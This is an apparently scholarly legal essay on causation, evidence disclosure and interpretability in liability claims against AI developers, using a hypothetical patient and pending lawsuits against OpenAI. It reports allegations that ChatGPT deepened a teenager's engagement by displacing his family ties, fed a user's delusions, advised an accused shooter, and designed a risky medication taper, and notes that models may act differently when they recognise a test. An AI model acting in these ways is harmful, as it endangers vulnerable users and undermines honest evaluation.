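The replay test cannot show what the patient would have done after a warning. The fact that she asked the assistant helps her case, since people who have made up their minds rarely ask. But she had already bought the painkiller and had taken it for headaches before she was on blood thinners. Suppose the judge concludes that there is a 60% chance she would not have taken it if the assistant had warned her.

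Both links now pass 50%. But the missing check mattered only if its absence caused the wrong answer and a warning would have changed what she did, and the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The check would therefore probably have made no difference. Including the link to the injury lowers the overall probability further. If the only evidence for that link is the Danish figure of 55%, the overall probability is about 25%. If her medical file makes it 90% likely that the painkiller caused the bleed, she needs a probability of at least 74% that a warning would have changed what she did, because 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.9 is about 0.5.

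The same problem arises if the app kept no record and it is uncertain whether the assistant gave the answer. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) deals with cases where nobody knows whether someone was exposed to a suspected cause. It multiplies the probability that the exposure caused the harm by the probability that the exposure happened.

Courts rarely multiply probabilities this way. English judges treat a past fact as certain once they find it more likely than not, so a judge who considered each link in the patient's chain separately would decide in her favour. American judges usually tell jurors that the claimant must prove each element of the claim to that standard, but don't tell them to combine the probabilities. Causation is normally a single element, though, so jurors who considered the whole chain at once could reasonably decide against her on the same evidence.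 The wording of the verdict form might therefore determine who wins.

Florida's state courts have a stricter rule. In *Nielsen v. City of Sarasota* (1960), the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant relying on circumstantial evidence may not build one inference on another unless the evidence for the first excludes every other reasonable inference. A 75% result from a replay test would not meet that standard. Federal courts in Florida need not follow the rule.

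Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this problem since at least 1977, when Jonathan Cohen set it out in *The Probable and the Provable*. Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct if each one assumes that the earlier links hold. But if courts always multiplied, a claimant would need about 79% on each of three links to reach 50% overall, and claims against long chains of companies would nearly always fail. The American scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors instead compare the two sides' complete stories and choose the more plausible one. That is a fair description of how people reason, and it might help the patient if the insurer offers no coherent story, but it does not remove the 55% chance that the missing check made no difference. Some laws address the problem more directly by presuming causation in certain circumstances.

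### When a person acts on the output

A text answer injures people only when someone acts on it, so the defendant can argue that this person's decision broke the causal chain, or in American terms that it was a superseding cause. The argument usually fails if the chance of such a decision is what made the defendant's conduct risky. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation will decide many of the pending negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots, and that the results will depend heavily on the facts.

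Cases about medical advice are the easiest for claimants. The patient asked whether the painkiller was safe and did what the answer suggested. She did not know the danger, so her choice was not informed. The insurer could still argue that she should have read the leaflet in the box. Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A reduction seems possible, but refusing all compensation would be harsh, since she asked because she wanted to be careful.

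The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, need a longer argument to prove causation. They sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to taper off her anti-seizure medicine, Law360 reports. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the complaint describes a reduction from 400 milligrams a day to nothing, and that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death. OpenAI could argue that she had already decided to stop and would have done so without a schedule, and that people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. The parents would answer that stopping such a drug without supervision is dangerous, and that a refusal might have sent her back to her doctor.

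The Florida pastor alleges in his suit that ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, Law360 reports. He has to show that he would have gone to a doctor if the advice had been better, and that the doctor would have found and treated the problem in time.

#### Suicide

Claims over suicide meet more resistance. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a merely negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it, but can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. English law is more favourable to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident left a man severely depressed, and he killed himself almost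 six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression had impaired his judgement.

The California rule helps to explain how families have framed their claims against OpenAI. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. Tying the harm to an upgrade also helps them show that the company's choice led to the output, because an expert could replay his later messages through the older model and see whether the replies differ. It would be harder to show how several months of different replies would have affected him, because each of his messages depended on the reply before it.

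The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace Adam Raine's ties to his family to deepen his engagement, and that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline without stopping it. If the family can prove the tracking, it would matter for legal causation, because OpenAI could hardly call his death unforeseeable if its software was recording his decline. OpenAI answers that the full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it, Bloomberg Law reports. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also argues his misuse of the platform caused his actions.

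The earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to but-for causation, because he might have died even without ChatGPT. They are a weaker argument against legal causation, since safeguards against self-harm should protect vulnerable users in particular. The misuse argument is similarly weak if the misuse was foreseeable.

Mathias Habib, by contrast, had no history of mental health problems when he died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Ruling out other causes is a standard way to prove causation in medicine, but it works badly here because many people who die by suicide have no known mental health condition (54% across 27 US states, according to a 2018 report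 by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention). The content of the conversations is therefore probably more important evidence than the lack of another explanation.

These claims are still pending. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. If they reach a jury, California law will require jurors to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. Jurors will not have to calculate relative risks. The jury that awarded damages against Meta and Google in March 2026 must have found that Instagram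 and YouTube were substantial factors. But California's standard instruction also keeps the but-for test, so OpenAI can still argue that a death would have happened anyway.

One federal ruling bears indirectly on causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A state lawsuit concerns her death, and a federal lawsuit brought for his estate concerns his. OpenAI argued that the federal case should give way to the state one. In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, decided on 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, Daily Journal (2026) reports (see also The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He reasoned that causing the mother's death was not necessarily the same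 as causing the son's. The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, but the distinction is sound, because the same conversations could have made Soelberg fear his mother without making him suicidal, or the reverse.

#### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, is suing OpenAI, and at least one survivor has filed a separate suit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused on weapons and on when and where he would find the most people, and that OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

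The widow relies on two failures, one of which is that ChatGPT gave the advice. OpenAI could reply that anyone can find out when a student union is busy, and that the attack would have happened regardless. But the widow's claim concerns her husband's death, not the attack as a whole. He was visiting the campus on business, so if the advice determined the hour of the attack, he might well be alive without it, even if the gunman had come at another time and shot somebody else.

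The other alleged failure is that ChatGPT did not raise the alarm. The complaint argues that the conversations, taken together, showed that the accused had a plan, possibly specific to his university, CyberScoop reports. The widow says OpenAI should have built in safeguards to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS. On this theory, she has to prove that a reviewer would have recognised the danger and that the police would have taken the report seriously and acted in time. A replay test might show that a better filter would have flagged the conversations, but it cannot show what the police would have done.

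OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not foresee the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reports. It also invokes the First Amendment, which the widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

American law does not usually require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which required a psychotherapist to protect a woman whom a patient had threatened to kill. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. The claim over the advice therefore looks stronger than the claim over the failure to raise an alarm, because giving advice is something ChatGPT did. But in both claims, a third person's deliberate crime came between OpenAI's conduct and the death, which makes this a much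 harder case than the patient's.

### When more than one company may have caused the harm

Suppose, as before, that the original model approves the dangerous combination in 2% of runs and the fine-tuned one in 10%. By the same arithmetic as for the missing check, fine-tuning accounts for at least 80% of the wrong answers. The developer may still be responsible for more than the other 20%. Suppose a careful developer would have trained a better model, which would have been wrong in only 3% of runs after the same fine-tuning. Then the weakness of the original model accounts for at least 70% of the wrong answers.

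The two shares add up to 150% because at least half of the wrong answers needed both failures, and would have disappeared if either company had done its work properly. Each company's failure passes the but-for test, so the patient needs no special doctrine. She can recover in full from either company if she proves the rest of her claim. The obstacle is practical: nobody can run the test on the better model because it does not exist. A later version in which the developer corrected the weakness might be an acceptable substitute.

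The but-for test gives the wrong result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If the patient had asked two assistants and both had said yes, each company could argue that she would have taken the painkiller anyway because of the other assistant's answer. American courts commonly treat each sufficient cause as a cause in such cases. The same reasoning could apply if the original model would have given the wrong answer without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning would have made even a sound model give it.

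Alternative causation deals with a different uncertainty, in which only one defendant caused the harm but nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held both liable. Section 830 of the German Civil Code contains a similar rule.

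This doctrine fits the patient's case imperfectly, because both hunters in *Summers* had been careless. Here, the original model may never have had a warning about blood thinners, or it may have had one that fine-tuning removed. If fine-tuning removed the warning, the developer may have done nothing wrong, and it would be unfair to make it pay merely because it cannot prove this. The doctrine should apply only if the patient first shows that both companies were at fault, for example because the original model's warnings were unreliable and the fine-tuning was careless, and it remains unclear which failure produced her answer.

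Market-share liability comes from litigation over DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court held that a claimant who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug could recover from each in proportion to its market share. A maker could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills the claimant's mother took. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in 1992 and held that each maker could be liable for the full damage.

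Market shares were a reasonable guide because the DES pills were interchangeable. General-purpose models are not, and comparing the shares of a developer and an integrator would be meaningless because they do not compete in the same market. Dividing liability by share could work if an app distributes questions among several developers' models and keeps no record of which one answered. A court could then combine each model's share of the traffic with its error rate in replays. If one model handles 70% of the questions and is wrong 1% of the time, and another handles 30% and is wrong 4% of the time, the second produces 12 of every 19 wrong answers, or about 63%. But this would be a new use of the doctrine, and many American courts have refused to extend it beyond DES.

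The remaining doctrine, loss of chance, treats a reduced chance of a good outcome as a loss that the law can compensate. It would suit the pastor's case if earlier treatment might have prevented his injury but probably would not have. Courts disagree about whether to allow it. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delay had cut another cancer patient's chance from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected the claim three to two. French courts apply the doctrine widely.

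If a court extended proportional damages to the patient, a 45% probability that the model caused her harm would entitle her to €18,000 of her €40,000 loss, rather than nothing. But defendants could benefit too. A patient with a 70% probability would receive €28,000, instead of the full €40,000 under the ordinary test. For the applicant, proportional damages may be the only realistic measure of his loss, since even a fair ranking would not have guaranteed him the flat.

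Loss of chance leaves open how the developer and the integrator should divide responsibility. A court could make each company pay for the risk it added, which in the example above would be 8 percentage points for the integrator's fine-tuning and 2 for the developer's original model. The Principles of European Tort Law, a draft that a group of academics published in 2005, similarly divide liability among uncertain alternative causes according to the probability that each one caused the damage. Dividing liability this way would spare the developer from paying for the integrator's mistakes, but it would ignore the wrong answers that occurred only because both companies failed. If the integrator were bankrupt, the patient would also recover only a fifth of her loss.

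## Getting the evidence out of the companies

The companies hold most of the evidence the patient needs, including the records for a replay test, and some of it may disappear before she finds a lawyer.

### What she needs and how long it lasts

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the conversation | The insurer or integrator, and for a time the developer | The developer's copy may last only weeks (OpenAI's standard period in 2025 was 30 days) |
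| Exact model version | The developer, including any fine-tuned version it hosts | The developer retires it, often within a year or two |
| Instructions | The integrator and the developer, each for its own | A company overwrites them unless it keeps old versions |
| Fine-tuning data | The integrator | The GDPR requires the integrator to delete members' conversations once it no longer needs them |
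| Test results | Whoever ran the tests | A non-EU developer's representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years, but most other test records have no fixed period |
| Complaints and incident reports | Each company, and sometimes a regulator | Each company largely decides how long to keep them |

Even a log that survives may not contain the information she needs. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial on AI evidence, points out that engineers decide years in advance what to log. To save money, they may record only one request in 100, or record that the service responded but not which model version it used.

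When a developer retires a model, customers can no longer use it or, usually, any fine-tuned version of it. The weights may still exist. Anthropic promised in November 2025 that, for as long as it exists, it will preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. But a customer's fine-tuned version is not a public release, so a promise like this might not help the patient. An expert would also need the software, filters and instructions used with the model at the time. The patient has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so she could sue in time and still find that nobody can run the assistant any more.

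She should therefore first write to the insurer, asking it to preserve all the evidence and to pass the request up the supply chain. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. EU law has no general equivalent, but some national laws help. French judges, for example, can order measures to preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins. The insurer cannot cite the GDPR's right to erasure as a reason to delete the conversation, because that right does not cover data needed for a legal claim.

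### What developers publish

Developers publish some information voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how each company built its main model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40.69.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66), Writer | 78 |
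| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, xAI (14), Midjourney (14) | 15 |

The average was 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Part of the decline probably comes from stricter scoring, since Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information they had published before. Developers were most secretive about how they built their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 points in that area.

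The index is only a rough guide to what a claimant can find out, since even a developer with a perfect score would not have published her conversation with the model. Some indicators would help her, such as whether the developer publishes a log of changes to the model, but others concern water use or the organisation chart.

More openness about training might not help much either. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers still know little about how training choices affect fairness in a finished product. It recommends that model suppliers disclose whom they supply, and that companies using the models disclose how they personalise the system. Those disclosures would help the applicant more than a description of the training data, because he does not yet know which companies were involved in his rejection.

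### What the AI Act makes companies write down

The AI Act requires developers and integrators to document a great deal, but almost none of it goes to the people they might injure.

| Document | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model, including how the developer trained and tested it (Article 53) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
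| Information about the model's abilities and limits (Article 53) | Companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
| Summary of the training content (Article 53) | The public | August 2025 |
| Reports of serious incidents involving models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| Instructions for using a high-risk system | The deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
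| Technical documentation and automatic logs of a high-risk system | The companies keep them, and authorities can ask for them | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Developers of general-purpose models put on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep logs for at least six months, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The logging duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

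Neither invented case clearly involves a high-risk system. The patient's assistant could be one if the law treats it as a medical device that needs outside certification, but the insurer would call it an information service. The list of high-risk uses does not include choosing private tenants, so the landlord's tool may be covered only if it assesses whether applicants can pay.

A system already on the market when the duties begin also stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An integrator that replaces the general-purpose model inside its product has arguably made such a change. Integrators do this often, so the exemption may matter less than it appears.

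Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendments, they get these documents through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could use this power to investigate the landlord's tool, but the applicant would not be entitled to see the file. By contrast, a company facing a penalty from the AI Office can see the Office's file on terms the two negotiate. The Office must publish its decisions in such cases, so an injured person may eventually be able to cite one.

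The documents can still help a claimant who has reached court, because her lawyer knows from them what to ask for. A developer that had to record its test results for the AI Office cannot easily claim to have none.

### The right to an explanation

The AI Act gives individuals one right to information, in Article 86. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, it must, on request, give the affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

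Nobody made a decision about the patient, so Article 86 does not help her. It could help the applicant if the landlord's tool is on the high-risk list.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments do not list it among the postponed provisions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that dates the amendments do not address stay the same, and ComplexDiscovery states that the right has applied since August. This seems correct, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A landlord could therefore argue that he owes no explanation until then, because no system yet counts as high-risk. If a tool is already on the market by then, its deployer could also argue that the exemption for older systems covers Article 86. The applicant would answer that legislators would have listed the right if they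 had wanted to postpone it. No court has settled the question, and the applicant has a better chance under the GDPR.

### What the applicant can get under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The first copy is free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The applicant can ask the landlord for his application, his rank and any notes the tool produced about him. He can also find out who else received his data. In a January 2023 case against Austria's postal company, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know who the recipients are, not just a category such as "IT providers". The reply should therefore name the integrator, and probably the developer if its servers processed the application.

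A person significantly affected by a decision based solely on automated processing is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. An Austrian court had already ruled that the credit agency owed the customer a better explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to do so.

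The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency might, for example, show how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

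If the applicant can show that the ranking decided his case, the landlord owes him such an explanation and would need the integrator's help to give it. A language model contains no formula for a good tenant, but the integrator can rerun the application with different details and might report that he ranked 84th with four moves in five years and would have ranked 11th with two. That would be a good explanation, unlike the model's own account of the ranking, which might be false.

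This is still not enough for him to prove discrimination. The integrator chooses which details to vary and has little reason to try a different surname unless he asks. To show that the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, he would also need other applicants' ranks, but Article 15 covers only his own data.

The patient should also send an access request, because her conversation with the assistant is personal data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a man wanted his dental records because he suspected malpractice. The Court held that he was entitled to a free first copy and did not have to give reasons, so the insurer cannot refuse merely because she is preparing a lawsuit. This may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies would probably cite such a rule against people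 preparing claims. Even under the current rules, an access request will not get her the integrator's instructions or test results.

### Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive

She needs a court order to get those. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive requires that national courts be able to order disclosure, but only once she has sued. The European Union did not change national rules on disclosure before trial.

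She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. This must require less than proof, since she is asking for the evidence she needs to prove her case. Her hospital file, a screenshot of the answer and the warning in the painkiller's leaflet should be enough against the insurer and the integrator. If she has no screenshot, her own account of the conversation might be enough, but courts could differ.

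The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Under the recitals, this includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already has. The integrator might therefore have to compile a list of complaints about drug answers. A court probably could not also make it run the patient's question 4,000 times, because that would produce new evidence. A court-appointed expert could do this if the integrator provided access. Article 9 does not require anyone to keep evidence, so a conversation that the insurer deleted before the patient sued is no longer at its disposal.

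The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering everyone's legitimate interests, including those of third parties. The patient can reasonably expect to get her own conversation, the instructions in force that day, the record of changes to the assistant and the tests on drug interactions. She is much less likely to get the full conversations of thousands of other members.

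A trade secret does not automatically entitle a company to withhold evidence. The judge weighs the interest in secrecy and can protect the secret, for example by letting only the lawyers and experts see the integrator's instructions.

The judge can also require the defendant to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could matter a great deal to a claimant who would otherwise receive a million lines of server logs.

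If the insurer shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the patient may also have to hand over messages or receipts that suggest she would have taken the painkiller anyway. A defendant that fails to disclose evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective.

#### Only defendants have to disclose

Disclosure under Article 9 is limited to companies the claimant has sued. If the patient sues only the insurer, the judge cannot use Article 9 to order the developer to hand over its tests. The insurer may have a contractual right to some of the integrator's documents, but it is unclear whether documents a defendant could request from someone else count as being at the defendant's disposal.

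She can add the developer as a defendant, but she needs a plausible claim that the model itself was defective, and the documents that would show this are the ones she is trying to get. She could try similar questions on the developer's own chatbot or cite published tests. The results would not prove much about the model inside her assistant, but they might be enough to make her claim plausible.

Suing a company to get its documents can cost more than the documents are worth. Suppose the developer's documents would raise her chance of beating the insurer from 50% to 60%. If she would receive €40,000 by winning and pay €30,000 in costs by losing, the documents are worth €7,000 to her. But if her claim against the developer has a 60% chance of failing, and she would then owe €15,000 for the developer's lawyers, her expected loss from suing is €9,000, which is more than she gains from the documents.

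National law may let claimants get evidence from a developer they are not suing. German courts, for instance, can order a third party to produce documents unless that would be unreasonable. If the developer is American, a federal statute (28 U.S.C. § 1782) lets a US court order it to provide evidence for use in a foreign case, although the judge can refuse. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have extended disclosure beyond defendants for high-risk systems.

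The applicant cannot use Article 9 at all, because the Directive does not compensate discrimination.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

American discovery is much broader. Each side can demand anything relevant that is proportionate to the needs of the case, and can subpoena companies that are not part of the lawsuit. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows how much evidence this can produce and how much work it takes. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that the companies trained models on its articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) traces the dispute over the evidence through the court files.

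OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, rather than handing the data over. In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the erased data but not the file names and folder structure, so the experts could no longer rely on it. The two sides disagreed about who was to blame.

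That month, nearly a year after they had sued, the newspapers also learned that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and conflicted with privacy laws around the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots, like the one for conversations with a lawyer.

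A second judge upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, but its future preservation was limited to logs connected with certain web domains. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs.

The privacy objection deserves some weight. Millions of people who had nothing to do with the case had told ChatGPT about private matters such as their health and marriages, and some had deliberately deleted those conversations. Removing names does not always protect them, because a long conversation can identify its author. But the objection is less persuasive coming from OpenAI, which, as Cen and colleagues point out, has used people's conversations as training data. The court's eventual solution, a large anonymised sample, seems better than keeping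 everything or producing nothing.

The objection would be weak if the patient requested only her own conversation. It matters more if she wants other members' logs to show how often the assistant approved dangerous combinations. A replay test could often replace those logs, since it measures the error rate without exposing anyone else's questions.

### Why claimants still fail to get evidence

Few claimants have a newspaper's resources. Cen and colleagues studied 13 cases and groups of related cases about AI and older automated systems, nearly all American. The sample shows how claimants fail, but not how often they fail in general, because the researchers started from well-known disputes, a casebook and news reports.

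A court will not order access to a company's evidence until the claimant shows why she needs it, and she cannot show this without access. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof". The clearest evidence comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples to suspects. Defendants sought its source code in 24 cases, and courts refused in 21, often because they considered the developer's published methods and studies sufficient. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), one of the three exceptions, the defence could point to a similar program in which an independent review had found an error that no validation study had revealed. The developer had offered access only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and automatic liability of $1 million for a breach.

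Companies also argue that the software did not make the decision. UnitedHealth is accused of using a program called nH Predict to cut off elderly patients' care, and says the program only guided its doctors. It asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The judge refused, partly because this would have meant litigating nearly the whole case for those patients and then possibly starting again for everyone else.

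When several companies are involved, each can say that another has the data. In *Mobley*, Workday says that its customers control the records of how applicants fared, although the records are on Workday's servers. The customers have told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday. Workday also said that it had no evaluation data on bias for one tool because the tool is "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although a company fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias.

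Sometimes the company never collected the evidence. In a case about CoreLogic, whose software screens tenants, the landlord's local staff saw only that an applicant had a criminal record, not that the record was a shoplifting charge prosecutors had already dropped. CoreLogic recorded race only for people whose names matched a criminal record, so no court order could have produced the figures needed to compare all applicants. In early 2026 an appeals court left CoreLogic not liable on any claim. The rental applicant could face the same obstacle if his landlord's tool keeps no data on ethnic origin.

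Disclosure can help people harmed by software get a remedy. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled people in Idaho challenged software that had cut their care budgets. They obtained its training data, formula and individual results, and the judge ordered the state to redesign it. They had also asked for records of accuracy tests, but the state had never done any. The software was a fairly simple statistical model that the state had built, so someone harmed by a general-purpose AI model should not expect the same success.

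Cen and colleagues identify seven things that companies have and claimants lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and the technical tools to run tests. They note that discussions of access to AI concentrate on the first four, although the last three are also critical. A claimant who received the patient's fine-tuned model on a hard drive could not use it without an engineer and suitable hardware. They also observe that one kind of access can often replace another. If the integrator will not reveal its instructions, for example, it could let an expert run tests with and without them.

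The paper proposes a three-part test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant cannot prove her case with what she has, but could with the company's level of access. If so, the judge divides the requested access's benefit to the claimant by its risk to the company, and does the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged wrong. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the ratio for minimum access. The company can then offer an alternative if it is equally useful for proving the case and does not lower the ratio.

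Anchoring the test to the minimum a claimant needs is a good idea, because it guarantees her something while discouraging excessive requests, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. Suppose she would have to spend €50,000 to build an equivalent set-up for replay tests, and providing access poses a €5,000 risk to the developer. The ratio of benefit to risk is 10. Suppose she instead asks for the weights of a model that would cost €100 million to train again, and the developer sees a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it €500 million. The risk is €5 million and the ratio is 20, so she would get the weights. The developer could not offer replay tests instead, because that would lower the ratio.

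The paper predicts that requests for weights will usually fail, so this cannot be the intended result. A judge would do better to measure the benefit of access by how much it adds to the proof. For the patient, replay tests would add nearly as much proof as the weights, with a thousandth of the risk.

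## What interpretability can and cannot show a court

With enough access, an expert could look inside the model as well as test it from outside. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, so in principle the patient could learn from it why the assistant approved the painkiller. Conditions for this research are unusually good. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can measure every number in a network exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly. They still struggle to explain how the network reaches an answer.

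### What the expert has to answer

A court needs answers to a few questions, and tests that use only inputs and outputs go a long way towards answering them.

| Question | What outside testing shows | What looking inside could add |
|---|---|---|
| Was the assistant defective? | How often it gives dangerous answers | Whether the errors share a cause that would affect other drugs too |
| Which company's choice produced the answer? | Whether the errors disappear when the expert reverses one company's choice | Whether fine-tuning suppressed a warning that the original model had |
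| Could the company have found the problem in time? | How many ordinary tests would have revealed it | Whether the weights contained signs of a failure that ordinary tests miss |
| Would a different design have avoided the answer? | How often the altered system still gives it | Why the alteration works, and whether it would work for other questions |

The replay test provides most of the middle column. Looking inside the model is more useful when that test doesn't work, for example because the failure is too rare to reproduce or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It could also help a claimant who alleges that a developer biased a model on purpose, as Robby Starbuck alleges of Google, although internal emails would probably help more.

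The Product Liability Directive gives companies a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Better methods of finding hidden faults in a model's weights would narrow that defence, even for companies that never use those methods, so the date a method became available could matter.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text in dozens of layers, where units called neurons do much of the calculation. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the text so far. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

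Researchers usually start by looking for a feature, a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds to something recognisable, such as the risk of bleeding. They can record which neurons are active when the model processes thousands of texts about bleeding and thousands of others. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In court, the other side would object that an expert who relies on these features is describing an approximation of the model.

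A feature that is active during the wrong answer may not have contributed to it. To find out, the expert can switch the feature off, strengthen it, or copy its value from another run, then check whether the output changes. If copying the bleeding-risk activity from a run that produced a warning changes the "yes" the patient received to a warning, that activity affects the answer. This is the but-for test applied inside the model. Large changes can put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use, so the expert should keep changes within the range that real conversations produce.

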